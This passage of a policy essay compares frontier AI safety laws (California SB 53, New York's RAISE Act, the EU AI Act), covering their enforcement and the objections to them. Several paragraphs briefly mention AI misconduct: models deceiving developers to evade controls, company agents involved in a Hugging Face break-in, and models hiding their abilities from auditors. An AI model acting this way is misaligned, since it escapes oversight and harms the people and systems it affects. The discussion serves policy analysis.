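Government testers offer a different kind of independence, because a company cannot shop around for a more lenient government office. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in these agreements in May. But the agreements are voluntary, and a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent an accident during training.

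### What binding rules require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first American state law written for frontier developers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them choose suitable precautions but makes them disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. New York, in its RAISE Act, and Illinois, in SB 315, have adopted similar approaches. The European Union's AI Act goes further by giving officials power over the models themselves.

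| Law | Main duties of large developers | Who verifies | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents | State officials, with no compulsory outside audit under SB 53 itself | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | January 2027 |
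| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, which can run its own tests | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

At Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. The maximum European fine would be about $2 billion, which is still less than the $3 billion that a three-month delay would cost in the earlier example of a profitable model. A company that compared only those two sums would release the model and pay the fine. But the European Commission can also require a company to restrict or recall a model, which would take away the income that gave the company a reason to rush. No American state law in the table gives officials an equivalent power.

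The EU supplements its law with a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it meets its legal duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter normally requires a company to bring in independent evaluators for its most capable models, though it may go without them if a proper search finds nobody qualified. The company chooses the evaluators itself, which was one weakness of Gujarat's old system, but the EU also has a public authority that can run its own tests.

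### When the law enforces a company's own policy

California's SB 53 gives legal force to a framework that the developer writes and can rewrite. If the developer commits in its framework to testing monthly whether its model can help with biological weapons and then skips a month, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. But the developer can lawfully switch to yearly tests if it changes the framework and publishes the change with a justification.

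The law would not have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its pause commitment in February 2026. It would have required the company to publish a text and a justification, which it did. The law might do more about unacknowledged changes, since a company has to justify material ones, but only if officials compare the versions and decide that the explanation leaves something out.

This kind of law also discourages precise commitments, because a court can enforce a promise to run twenty specific tests more easily than a promise of "appropriate testing". The legislature limited the problem by listing the subjects that every framework must cover. It could also require companies to give notice before loosening a commitment, or hold them to the old text for any model already in training. Either rule would let companies correct mistakes while making it harder to drop a safeguard just as it became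 expensive.

Even so, unlike voluntary frameworks, the law gives the company a definite text to follow at any given time and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. This prohibition reaches further than the FTC's general power over deception, because the attorney general does not have to show that a false statement was likely to mislead consumers.

Ziosi treats SB 53 as a first step whose value depends on decisions California still has to make. Officials must settle which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework has to be, and how to separate urgent incident reports from minor ones. The Carnegie report also calls for better arrangements for independent evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

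The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why incident reporting needs attention. Most critical safety incidents, as SB 53 defines them, involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in, which injured nobody, meets that test, even though it taught outsiders a great deal about the danger.

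### Bills before Congress

Federal law could replace all the state rules, but Congress is deadlocked, and Trump opposes new legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

The companies' own proposals would give the government different powers. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI favoured compulsory federal testing of the most capable models before release, but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could release them. Officials who found a danger would then have to persuade the company to hold the model back, or find another law to stop the release. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let the government halt training, but only for 45 days and after a demanding court process. It would also remove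 most of the state laws. The compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would be more automatic, because officials would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous.

These proposals could work together, but they will not help while they remain drafts. A fixed wait would give federal testers time to finish, and a power to extend it would give their findings some effect.

### Enforcement so far

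There is no public record of a regulator fining a frontier AI company, or withdrawing one of its models, for breaking its safety framework. New York's law has not taken effect, California's is less than a year old, and the EU gained its power to fine only in August, so it is too early to conclude that these laws do not work.

Other laws have come into use sooner. The break-in at Hugging Face led to a class action against OpenAI, based partly on a California computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, over young people's safety and mental health rather than catastrophic risk. These cases, and the use of export controls to hold back models, suggest that officials and victims will use whatever law is available when the specialised one is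 missing or untested.

### Objections to binding rules

David Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture, that rules protect the large companies that can afford them, rests partly on the fact that a fixed compliance cost takes up more of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of $20 million a year would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, 4% of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million, and the entire revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by placing its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, so each exemption that protects competition leaves some of that danger uncovered.

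Large companies can also capture the rulemaking process. The Cato Institute points out that smaller developers were not included when six companies agreed to the White House accord, although its standards may eventually govern them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes a similar complaint from August. The leading companies met officials at the White House to end confusion over the rules for frontier models, and smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept the rulebook private. Publishing the rules and letting everyone comment would answer much of this objection, so it is stronger against private agreements like these than against a public statute with a size threshold.

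An executive's support for a law is weak evidence of the law's quality. Whether the law would burden its supporters is a better guide. A mandatory delay would hurt Anthropic while it was near the lead, but a bill that removed state laws and made federal intervention difficult would suit it much better.

The second objection is that law moves too slowly. If the length of tasks that AI agents can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold during a two-year legislative process. The Carnegie paper accepts that acting too early can lock in bad rules and acting too late can leave people exposed. It recommends starting with laws that generate evidence. Legislators can also set lasting duties, such as a waiting period before use or a ban on misleading the auditor, and let officials update the tests. Most of the delay then comes from passing the first law, which is a reason to start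 before the details are settled.

A shortage of competent auditors is harder to fix by drafting better law. Few people understand frontier models, and the companies can outbid a public body for them. The Carnegie report's list of contributors gives an idea of how small the field is. Since finishing work on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and another to the California emergency office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean an auditor may be judging a future employer.

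The results from Gujarat are somewhat encouraging. When the fee covered honest work, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use. The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits that Duflo and colleagues tentatively valued at $7,300. But those auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and good fees can't immediately produce people who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Several years of steady, well-paid work might train more of them, especially if a levy funded it and no single company could end it.

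Foreign competitors are the last difficulty. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A Chinese developer did not sign the White House accord and does not have to follow California's rules unless it does business in the state. The EU can regulate foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, but it cannot regulate every copy that a European downloads.

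Domestic law can still reduce accidents in domestic laboratories, but the delays it imposes matter more when a country's lead over foreign rivals is short. A 60-day wait uses up two-thirds of a three-month lead but only about a sixth of a one-year lead. Legislators could therefore require monitoring and independent audits immediately, since these need not stop training, and reserve long compulsory pauses for when they have an international agreement or good evidence of a comfortable lead.
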